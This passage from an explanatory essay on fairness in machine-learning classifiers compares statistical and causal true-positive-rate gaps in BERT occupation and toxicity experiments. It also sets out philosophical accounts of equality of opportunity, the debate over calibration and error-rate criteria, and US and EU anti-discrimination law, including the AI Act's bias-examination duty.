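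The causal gap was closer to zero for nearly all occupations. Chen and colleagues list seven in which the two gaps had opposite signs. The table gives three of them, with positive numbers favouring women.

| Occupation | Statistical TPR gap | Causal TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| DJ | −11.5 points | +0.8 |
| Physician | +10.5 points | −0.5 |
| Pastor | +1.3 points | −8.8 |

The causal gap for DJs and physicians is less than one point, too small for "opposite directions" to mean much. These occupations are more useful for showing that a statistical gap of 10 points or more can exist even when gendered words make almost no difference. Pastors are a more interesting case because the classifier recognised female pastors slightly more often than male ones, even though female words made it less likely to recognise a pastor. Something else in the women's biographies must have offset that penalty, and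 an auditor who measured only the statistical gap would have missed the penalty.

The two gaps also respond to different remedies. Chen and colleagues trained BERT on the biographies in several ways, such as adding a copy of each text with the gendered words swapped, or giving more weight to examples from under-represented combinations of gender and occupation.

| Training method | RMS statistical TPR gap | RMS causal TPR gap |
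|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 points | 1.5 points |
| With swapped copies | 6.5 points | 0.1 points |
| With reweighting | 4.6 points | 0.4 points |
| With both | 4.6 points | 0.1 points |

Accuracy stayed between 95.5% and 95.8% throughout. Swapping nearly eliminated the causal gap but reduced the statistical gap by only a point, which is no more than the typical variation between training runs. A developer who tested a swapping method only with swapped sentences would miss the remaining statistical gap.

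On a second task, detecting toxic online comments, the remedies worked against each other. The groups were comments that mention women and comments that mention men. With ordinary training, BERT recognised toxic comments about women 2.8 points less often than those about men (the statistical gap), but changing a toxic comment to mention women instead of men raised its chance of recognition by 2.3 points (the causal gap). Reweighting reversed the statistical gap, so that toxic comments about women were recognised 2.1 points more often, and widened the causal gap to 4.9 points.

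A classifier with no causal gap can still have a statistical gap. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues set the weight of every gendered word in a bag-of-words classifier to zero. This necessarily removed the causal gap for all 28 occupations, but most of the statistical gaps remained. Other words still distinguish women's biographies from men's, as De-Arteaga and colleagues had found with scrubbed text. The 2025 study by An and colleagues also measures a causal gap, by putting hundreds of first names into the same biographies. It therefore doesn't capture gaps that come from other differences between women's and men's biographies.

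In principle, swapping an applicant's group can distinguish Hardt and colleagues' scenarios. If wealth stays fixed, the swap changes the best score in Scenario I but not in Scenario II. Whether wealth should stay fixed is a moral question. Someone who thinks the second group is poor because of past discrimination may think a fair lender should correct for the group's lack of wealth, and no experiment on the classifier can show whether that view is right.

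### What philosophers mean by equality of opportunity

Political philosophers debated equality of opportunity for decades before computer scientists adopted the term. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) compares the classifier criteria with several versions of the ideal.

Formal equality of opportunity requires that positions be open to everyone and that selectors judge applicants only by relevant qualifications. How applicants got those qualifications doesn't matter, so an employer who requires a degree from everyone meets this standard even if prejudice keeps women out of universities. Heidari and colleagues equate formal equality of opportunity with removing the sensitive attribute from a classifier's inputs.

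The version of equality of opportunity drawn from John Rawls requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their background. Luck egalitarians go further and hold that nobody should be worse off through circumstances outside their control. The economist John Roemer proposed measuring a person's effort by their rank within their own group. In Heidari and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob both have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. If education stands for effort, the Rawlsian version gives Alice and Bob equal prospects. Roemer's version gives equal prospects to Alice and Ben, who each rank first among applicants of their own sex, and may place Bob below Alice.

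To connect this with classifiers, Heidari and colleagues distinguish what a person receives from what they ought to receive given the things they can be held accountable for. The difference is the advantage the classifier hands out through its errors. A fair classifier gives people who ought to receive the same the same chances of that advantage. Each statistical criterion then corresponds to a moral assumption:

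| Criterion | What a person ought to receive | Resulting version of the ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Equalised odds | What their true label indicates | Rawlsian |
| Demographic parity | The same as everyone else | Rawlsian |
| Equal precision for every predicted class | What their predicted label indicates | Luck egalitarian |

Heidari and colleagues illustrate the last row with drunk driving. The law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they take, even though only some of them cause an accident, because we regard the accident itself as a matter of luck. In this case, the predicted risk is a better guide than the outcome to what people are accountable for.

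On this reading, the impossibility theorems are less troubling than they look. Equalised odds and equal precision reflect different views of what people are accountable for, and usually at most one of these views is right in a given setting. Heidari and colleagues conclude that there is often no moral reason to want both. This seems right in theory, but it does little to settle the COMPAS dispute, because the two sides disagree about which view applies.

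Hardt and colleagues' criterion is the half of equalised odds that concerns people in the favourable class, so it inherits the assumption in the first row. That assumption is doubtful for hiring. Rawls compares people with equal talent and willingness, while TPR parity compares only people who already hold the qualification. Suppose two equally talented children had unequal access to medical school, and only one became a surgeon. They are in different rows of the confusion matrix, so TPR parity never compares them. In this respect the criterion is closer to the formal version of equality of opportunity, but it is stricter in another, because a classifier that ignores sex completely can still have a large TPR gap.

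Medicine is an easier case. A patient with pneumonia has a claim to treatment because they need it, however they caught the disease. A newer version of the framework makes room for claims like this. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, use a principle called fair equality of chances, which replaces effort with "deservingness", a term that can cover need and rights as well as merit. In symbols, a system $h$ satisfies it if the distribution $F^h$ of benefits or harms is the same for any two groups $s$ and $s'$ at each level $d$ of deservingness:

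$$F^h(\cdot\mid s,d)=F^h(\cdot\mid s',d).$$

Equality of opportunity is the special case in which the benefit is a positive prediction and the auditor looks only at people whose true label is positive. In the general form, an auditor must name the benefit or harm at stake, the characteristics that should make no difference, and those that may. Truong and colleagues propose the general form for systems that generate text or images, where there may be no true label to condition on. They leave it to experts and the people affected to decide which characteristics belong in which category.

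### Could a fair predictor have unequal error rates?

Some philosophers, including Brian Hedden, reject all error-rate criteria. *People are not coins* (2022) describes the imaginary case he argues from. Everyone receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and a predictor estimates who will throw heads by reading the labels. No method could be fairer. The people are then divided between two rooms, so that most coins in one room have chances near 0 or 1 and those in the other have chances near a half.

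Suppose half the coins in the first room have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance, while the second room has equal numbers of 60% and 40% coins. On average, half the people in each room throw heads. If the predictor predicts heads for every coin above 50%, its TPR is 0.90 in the first room and 0.60 in the second. Hedden examined eleven fairness criteria and found that all except calibration fail in a case like this. He concludes that none of those ten can be necessary for fairness.

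Robert Long makes a similar argument against equal false positive rates. Fabian Beigang compares trials in two scenarios. Error rates differ between religious groups in both, but in opposite directions, so anyone who judged bias by equal error rates would have to call the same trial system biased against Muslims in one scenario and against Christians in the other.

*Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) shares Hedden's and Long's intuitions about their cases but replies that the groups in them, unlike races, have no social importance and arise by random assignment. It is a coincidence if the people in one room get less informative coins, but if a credit score is less informative about black borrowers, there is probably a history behind it, and the same people may meet the same disadvantage at the next bank.

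Coins also differ from people because a coin's label contains everything anyone could know about the throw, leaving the predictor no room for improvement, while a lender can usually learn more about an applicant. With occupations, a woman already is or isn't a surgeon, so any uncertainty comes from the text or the classifier. The subtitle of *People are not coins* makes the general point that "morally distinct types of predictions necessitate different fairness constraints".

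Hedden's example shows that true positive rates can differ between groups without unfairness, so fairness does not always require equal rates. But the example is not a reason to ignore a gap between real groups.

Passing the coin case does not make calibration the true criterion either. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues against the common view that calibration is special because it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of those groups but not others. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) concludes more modestly that calibration may be required in one setting and equal error rates in another, so an argument from a single example does not carry over to the rest.

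### What the law requires

Anti-discrimination law in the United States and the European Union also allows some group differences if there is a good enough reason for them. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled that a company could not require a high-school diploma for promotion, because the rule excluded many black employees and a diploma had little to do with doing the job well. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the company's intentions were irrelevant, but that the rule would have been lawful if the work had required a diploma.

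Trying to remove a disparity can be illegal too. Patty and Penn discuss *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because using them would have meant promoting no black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled against the city.

Grazioso and colleagues explain that, under EU law, indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage compared with others. The rule is still lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Because the definition includes disadvantages that have not yet occurred, an audit can supply evidence before a system goes into use. Under the EU's directive on racial equality, such evidence can shift the burden of proof to the organisation, which must then show that it did not discriminate.

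The definition doesn't state which rates to compare. The modified loan classifier accepts 70% of repayers in both groups, but 60% of all orange applicants and 45% of all blue ones. A blue applicant could point to the difference in acceptance rates as the disadvantage. The lender could answer that creditworthiness justifies it, and equal TPRs might support that answer. Grazioso and colleagues compare conditioning on a legitimate factor, such as credit history, to the legal step of justifying a disadvantage. They add that conditioning can hide discrimination if the factor is a stand-in for race or sex, which is the same problem as in the promotion boards example.

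From 2 December 2027, under a 2026 regulation, the AI Act's duty to examine data for possible bias will apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring. Neither the Act nor the EU's data protection regulation prescribes a measure of bias, so providers and standards bodies have to choose one. A provider could report an RMS TPR gap or a difference in selection rates, for example. A court would still have to decide whether the disadvantage was serious enough to count and whether the provider had a good enough reason for it.
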